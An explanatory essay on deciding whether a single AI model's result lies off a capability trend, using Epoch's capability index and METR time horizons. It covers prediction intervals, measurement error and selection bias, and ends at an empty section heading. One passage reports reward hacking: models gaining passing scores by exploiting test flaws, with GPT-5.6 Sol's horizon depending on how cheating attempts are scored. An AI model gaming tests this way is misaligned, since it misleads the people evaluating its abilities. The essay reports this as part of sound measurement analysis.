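# When one AI model lands off the trend: how far a single result should change a capability forecast

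## What makes a model's result off trend?

Forecasts of AI capability estimate what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will first be able to do a given thing. Many forecasts extrapolate from past models. The forecaster plots the models' scores on some measure of capability against their release dates, fits a straight line through the points and extends it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) extended such a line three years, to October 2028, and forecast AI systems that can manage tasks that take a skilled person about 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called the forecast naive.

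The method runs into trouble when a new model lands off the trend line, because its score is compatible with several forecasts. Suppose the trend is now at 8-hour tasks and doubles every four months, which puts 64-hour tasks three doublings, or twelve months, away. Then a new model manages 16-hour tasks. If the result is a fluke, the forecast stays at twelve months. If every later model will be just as far ahead of the old line, two doublings remain and the forecast falls to eight months. If the doubling time has also dropped to three months, the forecast falls to six.

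A model's result is off trend when its score lies further from the fitted trend line than the scatter of past scores would suggest. To judge this, a forecaster needs the line, a way to measure distance from it, and some idea of how much models usually scatter around it.

### How a capability trend is built

Most trends of this kind use only frontier models, meaning models that set a new best score on the measure when they came out.

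The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR has a suite of about 230 tasks, each with a length that METR took from people's working times or estimated. A model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures:

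p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h and is a quarter of h when β = 1. Single estimates are rough, and METR's intervals often span a factor of two in each direction.

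Time horizons have grown by multiplication. On an ordinary axis such growth is a curve that gets ever steeper, so forecasters plot the logarithm instead:

log₂ h = a + b · (date)

On this scale, each increase of 1 is a doubling. Horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours have base-2 logarithms of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so if models reach them four months apart, the points lie on a straight line. On a line with slope b, the logarithm rises by 1 in every period of length 1/b, so the horizon has a constant doubling time of 1/b.

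The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, which the research institute Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and any one benchmark is useful only for a while: weak models all score close to zero on it and strong ones all score close to full marks. Different models have also taken different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues devised a way to stitch the results together. They gave every model one number for capability (C) and every benchmark one number for difficulty (D) and another for slope (α), and assumed that

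expected score = σ(α · (C − D))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the recorded scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models that have scores on benchmarks from both sets. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the current fit and scores for 264 models.

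The zero and unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty, for example, would change no expected score. Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, with no uncertainty interval on either, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between them. How much a point changes the expected score depends on the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on a benchmark with a gentle slope and about 13 on a steeper one.

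Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture everything about a model. Claude models did better than expected from their capability numbers on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The index is still good for studying trends because it is fitted without release dates, so when frontier scores lie close to a straight line over time, that pattern is not an artifact of the method. Ho and colleagues also compared their capability numbers with the logarithm of METR's time horizons and found a close, roughly linear relation (R² = 0.85). A straight-line trend on the index therefore corresponds approximately to a constant doubling time for the horizon.

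### From points to months

The residual is a model's score minus the value the trend line gives for its release date, so it is positive for a model above the line.

Points on an index mean little to most readers, and a forecaster who cares about dates wants the gap in time anyway. Dividing by the slope gives it:

months ahead of trend = residual ÷ (slope per month)

A model's residual in time is its horizontal distance from the trend line, or how much earlier or later it reached its score than the trend predicted. For time horizons, this is the residual in doublings, log₂(observed horizon ÷ trend horizon), multiplied by the doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, a model with twice the expected horizon is four months ahead, so METR's factor of two in each direction corresponds to four months in each direction.

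How much time a gap in points represents depends heavily on the slope of the trend line. Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before they answer, and to earlier models without that training. The older line rises about 6 points a year and the line for reasoning models about 14. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, when the older line was at 123.0. That 3.2-point lead put it about half a year ahead of its trend. On the line for reasoning models, the same lead would be less than three months.

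### How much scatter is normal

The line for reasoning models is a least-squares fit to the scores of 13 record-setters, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It rises 14.2 points a year, or 1.18 a month. None of the 13 scores is exactly on the line. OpenAI's o1 was 1.6 points above it and GPT-5 Pro was 2.2 points below, and the standard deviation of the residuals is about 1.2 points.

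Two different intervals go around such a line, and people often confuse them. The confidence interval describes how well the data fix the line itself, in other words where the average model of a given date should score. The prediction interval is the range in which the next single observation should fall with a stated probability if the trend holds. It has to be wider, because even someone who knew the true line perfectly would see the next model scatter around it. A new model's score calls for the prediction interval. Its textbook form is

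ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where ŷ is the value of the line at the new date x, s the standard deviation of the residuals, n the number of past models, xᵢ their dates and x̄ the average date. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The leading 1 under the root stands for the scatter of the new model, and without it the formula gives the confidence interval. For 3 September 2026 the line's value is 165.3. The 90% confidence interval is that value plus or minus 1.3 points, and the 90% prediction interval is plus or minus 2.4.

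Having few data points widens the prediction interval in three ways. The term 1/n grows. The sum in the denominator shrinks, so each month of extrapolation widens the interval more. And t rises, because a scatter estimated from a handful of models may be badly wrong. For a 90% interval, t is 1.80 with 13 models and 2.35 with five. If the line had rested on only the last five record-setters, with the same scatter, the interval for September would have been plus or minus 4.6 points, almost twice as wide. When a trend has a short history, a result can therefore miss the forecast by a lot and still not count as off trend.

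The textbook formula takes every score as exact and treats the models as independent draws around the line. Neither holds for the ECI, where each score has an interval of its own and each record-setter, by definition, beats the last. Epoch AI deals with the first problem by resampling. It has 500 alternative versions of all ECI scores, each consistent with the benchmark data, and refits the line in every one. Each refit yields an intercept a, a slope b, a residual standard deviation s and degrees of freedom ν, and Epoch averages the 500 resulting distributions:

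F(ECI at date t) = (1/500) · Σ F_ν((ECI − a − b·t) / s)

where F_ν is the Student-t distribution function and t is now the date. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of this average. For 3 September it spans 162.0 to 170.8, nearly twice the width of the textbook interval and lopsided, with 5.5 points of room above the line and 3.3 below.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after Epoch took the data for its trend line, so Astra is a fair test of it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives its score as 166. That was a record, but it was only 0.7 points above the line's value for that day, 165.3, which put Astra not quite three weeks ahead of the trend.

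Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, set a new record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174, against a previous high of 169 for Astra. That 169 is three points higher than Astra's earlier score. The table compares all three scores with the line fitted up to June 2026.

| Model and score | Line | Residual, points | Residual, months | Textbook 90% interval | Epoch's 90% interval |
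|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 166 (earlier score) | 165.3 | +0.7 | +0.6 | 162.9–167.7 | 162.0–170.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 169 (November) | 165.3 | +3.7 | +3.1 | 162.9–167.7 | 162.0–170.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 174 (November) | 167.9 | +6.1 | +5.2 | 165.4–170.4 | 164.4–173.9 |

Fable 5.2 is far off trend by the textbook interval but right on the edge of Epoch's. Its score is published as a whole number, which is too coarse to show which side of that edge it is on. Epoch's interval is the better guide because it accounts for the real uncertainty in the scores. Even a clear miss would not be very surprising by itself, since one on-trend model in ten should fall outside a 90% interval. With about seven record-setting models a year, that means a false alarm roughly every year and a half.

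Comparing November scores with a September line is also a problem because Epoch changed its calculation in between, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that a model's score can also shift when new results for other models enter the joint fit. A clean comparison requires refitting the line to the 13 older models' scores from the same edition as the new score. If those had all risen by one point, Fable 5.2's residual would drop to about five points and the model would fall inside Epoch's interval. Within a week of the *Brief*, Tim H (2026) raised a further doubt about the new scores in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Fable 5.2 is probably ahead of the old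 trend, but the estimate of five months is quite uncertain.

### Three ways to read the same gap

Suppose the gap is real and stands at 6.1 points. What it implies for later models depends on which of three things has happened.

An outlier is a result that is off trend for reasons that do not carry over to later models. It can come from a faulty test, a mix of benchmarks that happens to suit one model, or a genuine strength that nobody repeats. An outlier is not necessarily a mistake, since the model may be as good as its score suggests.

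A level shift is a lasting jump up or down, after which progress continues at the old rate. A new training technique would have this effect if it could be introduced only once and every later model used it.

A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress. Bogaart and colleagues mention one possible cause, the growing contribution of AI systems to AI research, which could speed up later progress. They add that Fable 5.2's score is "just one data point".

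Describing a slope change also requires a start date, called the breakpoint, because a faster rate opens a gap only gradually. If the breakpoint is 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 was released, the frontier must have climbed at nearly 29 points a year to get from the line's value on that day, 162.0, to 174 on 9 November. The slope ratio, which is the rate after the breakpoint divided by the rate before it, is then about 2. The next table shows what each reading implies for two models released two and four months after Fable 5.2, and when the frontier trend would reach a score of 180.

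| Reading of Fable 5.2 | Model of 9 January 2027 | Model of 9 March 2027 | Trend reaches 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 170.3 | 172.6 | mid-September 2027 |
| Level shift | 176.4 | 178.7 | mid-April 2027 |
| Slope change (ratio 2) | 178.8 | 183.5 | late January 2027 |

The earliest and latest dates are almost eight months apart, and the rows differ only in the interpretation of a single score.

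The January model's score should help a fair amount in showing whether Fable 5.2 was an outlier, because the forecast is six points higher if there was a level shift than if Fable 5.2 was an outlier. It would help much less in telling a level shift from a slope change. The forecasts for those two differ by only 2.4 points in January, about what the textbook interval allows for ordinary scatter, and by 4.8 points in March.

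If Fable 5.2 was an outlier, the next two models would not set records. The old line does not reach the record of 174 until the middle of April 2027, so models on that line would stay below the record for five months. Epoch's frontier line includes only models that were the best when they came out, so it would leave these out. A forecaster who wants to catch an outlier has to look at the best new releases whether or not they set a record. A long gap without a new record would also be informative, because The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median stay at the top of the index since GPT-4 at about seven weeks.

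Earlier models can also help. GPT-6 Astra should have scored about 168.7 in September if the rate doubled in June, or 165.3, on the old line, if Fable 5.2 brought a sudden jump. Its earlier score of 166 fits the jump and its November score of 169 fits the faster rate, so a three-point revision to one older score is enough to reverse the comparison. A later release may help settle the question. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as one of the two models that now top the index. Its score must therefore be above GPT-6 Astra's 169, but that is still compatible with all three readings.

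## How much of the gap could be measurement error?

An off-trend score may come from measurement error rather than the model's capability. METR's time horizon is a good case for estimating how much of the gap is error, because METR publishes an interval with each estimate and has tested its method in detail.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR first assigns every task a length. For most tasks, it times skilled professionals and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid measured time.

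A scoring program then marks each of the AI model's attempts as a pass or a fail, and METR fits the S-shaped curve introduced above to each model's results separately. A computer searches for the horizon h and the slope β that make this sum as large as possible:

Σ w · (S · log p + (1 − S) · log(1 − p))

Here S is the share of attempts that the model passed on a task, p is the curve's value for a task of that length, and w is the task's weight. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, and w is 1 divided by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four families of one task each.

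Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a fitted 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The same fit put its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. With that 50% horizon and β, the curve gives Opus 4.6 a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task, 56% for an 8-hour task and 46% for a 16-hour task.

To get an interval, METR draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again. Some draws include more tasks that the model can do than others, so the fitted horizon varies. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons form the interval. It describes how much the estimate would vary if METR had built a different set of tasks of the same kind. It doesn't include uncertainty about the shape of the curve or the lengths of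 the tasks.

### The intervals in months

An interval's width in doublings converts to months the same way a residual does. The table uses a doubling time of 131 days, which METR (2026) estimated in January for models released since 2023.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings | Width in months | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32–106 min | 1.7 | 7 | before |
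| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117–480 min | 2.0 | 9 | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170–729 min | 2.1 | 9 | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5.3–66 h | 3.6 | 16 | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5–55 h | 2.7 | 12 | after |

The last column refers to a fitting mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. The 131-day doubling time also predates the correction. With METR's faster estimate of 89 days, which covers models since 2024, every width in months shrinks by about a third, but the width for Claude Mythos Preview is still nearly eight months.

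These intervals are wide for judging whether a model is three months ahead of trend. When the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 4 hours 49 minutes, one of the original METR paper's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Those two values are almost four months apart on the trend.

A prediction interval around the trend line already allows for some of this error, because measurement error in the older scores added to their scatter. But it allows only for as much error as those scores had. The interval around Opus 4.6's score is more than twice as wide, in doublings, as the one around Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so a forecaster who judges Opus 4.6 by the scatter of models like Claude 3.7 Sonnet will call it off trend too readily.

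### Why the longest tasks give the least information

The newest models have the widest intervals because they are close to the top of the task suite. Of the 228 tasks, 31 would take a person 8 hours or longer, only five would take 16 hours or longer, and none would take more than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for just five of the 31.

On their own, the five longest tasks can hardly distinguish a model with a 12-hour horizon from one with a 24-hour horizon. Near the 50% mark, Opus 4.6's success curve falls by about ten percentage points each time task length doubles. If a model reliably solves one more of the five tasks, its success rate on them rises by 20 points, as much as the curve falls over two doublings. The fitted horizon would move by less than two doublings, because the other 223 tasks also enter the fit.

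The fit therefore depends heavily on the shorter tasks, and failing some of them can raise a model's estimated horizon. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. If a curve gives such a task a 99.9% chance of success and the model fails it, the sum that METR maximises drops by 6.9, compared with 0.9 for failing a task with a 60% chance. These failures make the best-fitting curve shallower, so it never gets very close to 100% and falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by replacing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

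Cotra (2026), a METR employee, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because there are few long tasks and their lengths are often guesses. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes her colleague David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact.

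On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and included a notice on its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Other suites have the same ceiling problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies the method to tasks that models must answer without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for the earlier GPT-5.5, and the S-shaped curve no longer fitted well. A ceiling hides progress on a benchmark that reports plain percentages, but it can make a time horizon estimate too high or too low, because there are few data near the crossing point to constrain it.

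### How much depends on METR's choices

The March correction removed a penalty on steep curves. METR's program had been subtracting a term proportional to β² from the sum it maximised, a common way to keep a fit from becoming extreme, and this made every curve slightly too shallow. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a shallower curve through those successes crosses 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, the penalty shortened the horizon instead. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is about six weeks of progress at the trend rate. The penalty had also made progress look a little faster than it was, because it raised the newest points and lowered the oldest.

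METR then considered other reasonable choices it could have made. The table shows their effects on the result for Opus 4.6, which was the top model at the time and the most sensitive to these choices. The entry for capped lengths is METR's range for recent models in general.

| Change to the method | Effect on the 50% horizon | Months of trend |
|---|---|---|
| One slope β shared by all models | −30% | 2.2 |
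| Other success curves | up to −35% | up to 2.7 |
| Private tasks only | −40% | 3.2 |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | −10% to −15% | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Adjustment for noise in task lengths | −36% | 2.8 |

Using one slope for all models is the strongest candidate to replace the current method. When METR left out one task family at a time and predicted each model's results on it from the rest, the shared-slope version predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of predictive accuracy and found the shared slope better on 11.

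The adjustment for noise is much less certain. When several people completed the same task, METR found that about 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of its best estimate of the true length. For researchers' guesses, the factor was four. METR probably overestimated many of the longest recorded task lengths, just as many of the top scorers on a noisy exam were probably lucky. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It could not rule out any reduction in the horizons between zero and 60%.

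The effects overlap, so the rows can't be added together. Using only private tasks and applying the noise adjustment lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 5 hours 20 minutes, which is five months of trend below the published figure and at the very bottom of its interval. Every change in the table lowers the estimate, so for a record-setting model near the top of this suite, the published 50% horizon is more likely too high than too low.

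The private-task result shows that an apparent lead can depend on a small share of the tasks. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and came out two and a half months before Opus 4.6. At a 131-day doubling time, Opus 4.6 should have had a horizon of about 7.5 hours. Its horizon was 12 hours, almost three months ahead of that projection. Without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, its horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes and the lead disappeared. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%.

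Nearly all of the difference came from four tasks in RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems. Opus 4.5 had passed them between 0 and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 passed them between 86 and 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised answers in simple checks. All four tasks reward step-by-step optimisation, which Opus 4.6 also did well at elsewhere. The passes were therefore probably genuine rather than the result of leaked solutions, but the lead may still be an outlier because this suite gives a lot of weight to that one strength.

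### When the score depends on the rules

A time horizon also depends on what counts as a pass. Some models get a passing score from the scoring program without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test. This is called reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, and several people then review them and decide the scores.

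The rule for counting attempts that involve cheating matters little for most models, but it decided the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026 METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The horizon can only rise from each of these rules to the next. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. Going from 11.3 to 71 hours is 2.7 doublings, or 11 months of trend, and going from 11.3 to 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or more than a year and a half. The choice of rule could therefore place the model below a trend line or far above it.

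None of the rules is right for every purpose. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempt out favours the model if it cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve. For a comparison with a trend, it matters most that the older models were scored under the same rule. Even then, the rule will affect newer models more if they cheat more often.

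The software around a model can affect its result as much as the scoring does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles that a model must explore and solve without instructions. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard software and 99.9% with a version that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model during a long session. The Foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The higher score may well be a better guide to what a customer can achieve with Astra, but a forecaster who compares it with older models' standard scores will mistake a 37-point gain from software for an improvement in the model.

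### Which errors cancel

Whether an error can make a model look off trend depends on whether other models have it too. For a time horizon, one can write

log₂(measured horizon) = log₂(true horizon) + c + e

where c is an error common to all models and e is peculiar to one. The common error raises or lowers every point by the same amount, and the fitted line moves with them. The new model's distance from the line is unchanged. Its own error e stays in the residual in full.

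Many complaints about METR's human times are about c. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people and on contrived tasks. If professionals in general would need twice as long as METR's testers, every model's horizon should be twice as long, and a model three months ahead of trend would still be three months ahead. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler estimated the size of such errors in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis with code written mostly by AI. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

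An error shared by all the models still matters for forecasting when models will reach a fixed task length, such as a month of work. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so the forecast date could be about five months too early or too late.

Errors that affect models differently are easy to find. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. METR concluded that GPT-4o and o3 really performed better in the old system, but that the other differences could be chance. Because the changes went in different directions, shifting the trend line would not correct for them.

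The most troublesome errors come from flaws in the shared task suite that affect only models of a certain strength. For example, overestimating the length of the longest tasks hardly affects weak models' results, because those models fail the tasks anyway. METR's noise adjustment barely changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 but greatly changed that of Opus 4.6. On a chart, this kind of error looks just like an acceleration. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the METR author quoted above, pointed out that systematically misjudging the length of long tasks could distort the apparent speed-up of 2025. ErnestScribbler adds that the doubling time itself could be off if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger testers, which the public data can't confirm or rule out.

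There may be a similar distortion further down the scale. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 26 AI models, allowing any rising relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI. They found the relation nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is barely harder for AI models than a two-minute one. A small gain in ability can therefore move a model across most of that range, which spans almost four doublings in task length, or well over a year of progress at 131 days per doubling. Current frontier models are far beyond this range, but GPT-4 and its successors were not, and their results help determine the trend line that forecasters use to judge new models.

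Because all models face the same tasks, errors in comparisons between models are somewhat smaller than the separate intervals suggest. METR resamples the tasks independently for each model, so its published intervals can't show how much smaller. A forecaster could instead draw one random set of tasks, refit every model on it, redraw the trend line and record the new model's residual. Repeating this many times would largely cancel out the errors that all models share, and the spread of the residuals would show how much of the gap depends on the particular tasks in the suite.

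### Can a few tasks drive the chart?

In December 2025, as METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.5, *How to game the METR plot* argued that people were reading far too much into single points. The frontier time horizon rose from about one hour to about four during 2025, but METR's task suite then had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an estimated horizon of 59 minutes, passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours. It passed none at two to four hours, where the suite had only six tasks, most of them apparently cybersecurity contests.

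The essay also notes that METR had published descriptions of the tasks. Many were security contests or machine-learning problems, which AI companies train their models on anyway. A company could therefore raise its models' horizons by training them on similar problems, deliberately or not. METR's comparison of public and private tasks can detect a model that has seen the solutions, but not one that has trained on similar problems, because that model would do better on the private tasks too.

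A commenter on the essay noted that Opus 4.5 scored 75% on the whole suite, GPT-5 70% and OpenAI's o3 66%, yet Opus 4.5 had twice the horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. If all 170 tasks had counted equally, the five-point gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 would have been eight or nine tasks, so near the top, two extra tasks would have moved a model roughly a month along the trend. Another commenter compared Opus 4.5's success rates with the trend separately for each range of task lengths. By eye, the model looked one or two months ahead, while its fitted horizon put it 4.5 months ahead. This estimate is rough, but it agrees with METR's later finding that the fitted curve tends to overestimate the horizons of the strongest models.

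*How to game the METR plot* goes further and suggests that the exponential trend is almost built into the method, since the essay could recover the trend from each model's average score alone. A METR employee replied in the comments that the S-shaped curve was not responsible. The employee fitted a straight line to each model's success rates instead and still found exponential growth. On this account, the trend is exponential because the task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' average scores on them have risen at a roughly steady pace.

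Writing for METR, the paper's author defended the long-run slope but conceded that individual points are imprecise. He wrote that because the tasks range over a factor of about 10,000 in length, it makes little difference to the slope whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. He thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Some arithmetic supports him. Between 2019 and the end of 2025, the frontier horizon doubled about a dozen times. If the last estimate was a full doubling too high, the average rate from the first model to the last would be off by about a twelfth. But the trend predicts only 0.6 doublings in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the same error there would raise the apparent progress to 1.6 doublings. METR's reply is therefore a good defence of the long-run trend, but it doesn't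 justify inferring an acceleration from the newest point. The critics and METR's own staff largely agree about the newest point.

### A longer suite changes the yardstick

METR has been adding longer tasks to address the ceiling. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks far longer than the originals, as well as more open-ended work. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

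Longer tasks should make the upper end of the curve more precise, provided that METR can establish how long they take people. Adding them also makes it harder to compare new estimates with old ones. When METR last expanded its task set, from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were largely the same. METR attributed the change mainly to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks.

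A 55% increase is 0.6 doublings, or almost three months of trend. Comparing GPT-5's new estimate with a trend line through the older models' old estimates would have wrongly credited GPT-5 with those three months. As with the revised ECI, a score from the longer suite should be compared with a trend line through earlier models' scores on that suite, even if that leaves fewer points.

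## Could the choice of models and comparisons create the gap?

Forecasters usually study the model that has just come top, often on the benchmark where it did best. Choosing models and benchmarks this way favours lucky results, so a model can look off trend even when the test is sound and the pace of progress has not changed.

### The best score is probably a lucky one

Suppose that three models are equally capable, and that a test measures each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The errors average out at around zero, but the model with the largest error comes first. For n such models, the expected error of the winner is

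σ · ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) the chance that a value drawn from it falls below x. The factor n is there because any of the models could win, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all the others score lower. The result is 0.85σ for three models and 1.54σ for ten.

If someone tests the top-scoring model again, its ability is the same but the new error averages zero. Its expected score therefore falls by 0.85σ if it had the highest of three scores, and by 1.54σ if it had the highest of ten.

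Real models differ in ability, which makes the expected fall smaller. If abilities are also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, the share of the winner's lead over the group average that should survive a retest is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Half of the lead should remain when abilities vary as much as errors do, and almost none when the models are nearly equal.

The top of the ECI in mid-2026 was close to that second case. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, all released between April and July, scores between 161.1 and 162.5. Each score has a 90% interval of about three points in either direction, or a standard error of roughly 1.8. If the four models were equally capable and their errors independent, the highest score should be 1.9 points too high, which is more than a month and a half of progress. The true bias is probably smaller, because the models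 took many of the same benchmarks and shared errors don't affect which model comes first. Fable 5, which scored highest, was only 0.8 points above the group's average.

Much of this bias also cancels when a forecaster compares a record-setter with a trend line through earlier record-setters. Those models also had the highest scores among their contenders, so the line is too high as well. The bias can still create a gap if the new model beat more contenders than the earlier ones did. Going from three contenders to ten adds 0.69σ to the winner's expected error, which is about 1.2 ECI points, or one month of progress.

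Selective attention is a bigger problem. People ask whether a model broke the trend after its score has already surprised them. If the scores of 13 models are normally distributed around an unchanged trend, the highest should be about 1.7 standard deviations above it. On Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, where the standard deviation is 1.2 points, that is about two points. A forecaster who picks the most surprising model from such a group and tests it as if it were the only one will find too many breaks.

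A retest needs new tasks of the same kind. Running a model on the same tasks again averages out the luck of individual attempts, but if the suite happens to contain tasks the model is good at, that advantage will remain in every rerun.

### Checking many measures

A normally distributed score has a 2.3% chance of landing two standard deviations or more above its trend. With ten independent measures, the chance that at least one does so is

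1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰ ≈ 0.21

If an unusually low score would also have attracted attention, the figure is 37%.

A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. The table assumes the same correlation between every pair of measures.

| Correlation between measures | Chance that at least one of ten is two standard deviations above trend |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 8% |
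| 1 | 2% |

The relevant correlation is between deviations from trend. Raw scores on almost any two benchmarks have risen together for years, so they correlate strongly even if their deviations are unrelated.

Correlation makes false alarms rarer, but it also makes confirmation less informative. Suppose one measure is at least two standard deviations above trend by chance. A second measure would also be that far above trend 2% of the time if it were independent of the first, and 18% of the time if the two had a correlation of 0.5. Five coding benchmarks that all show a jump are therefore much weaker evidence than five unrelated benchmarks that all show one.

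How far Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 without releasing it widely, was ahead of trend depends on the measure. It was around seven months ahead on an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, but almost exactly on trend on a cybersecurity benchmark from Microsoft, according to *How good is Mythos?*. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi found the same unevenness in Anthropic's own results. Mythos Preview scored 89% on a test of reading scientific figures, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 4.6, but its lead was only 86.9% to 83.7% on BrowseComp, a web-research test with little room left for improvement.

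Skeptics can also choose measures that favor their view. *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, by the cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus, called the model incrementally better than its recent predecessors and not a breakthrough. Zvi quotes Marcus adding that it was no better at biology than the last model. A single result that shows no improvement is as weak a basis for judging general capability as a single result that shows a large one.

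Epoch's cyber index is a better guide to cybersecurity than any single benchmark, because it combines many of them. People looked hard at cybersecurity, though, because Anthropic had said the model excelled there. The seven-month lead there may well be real, but it is a poor estimate of how far ahead the model was in general.

### Rates between two releases

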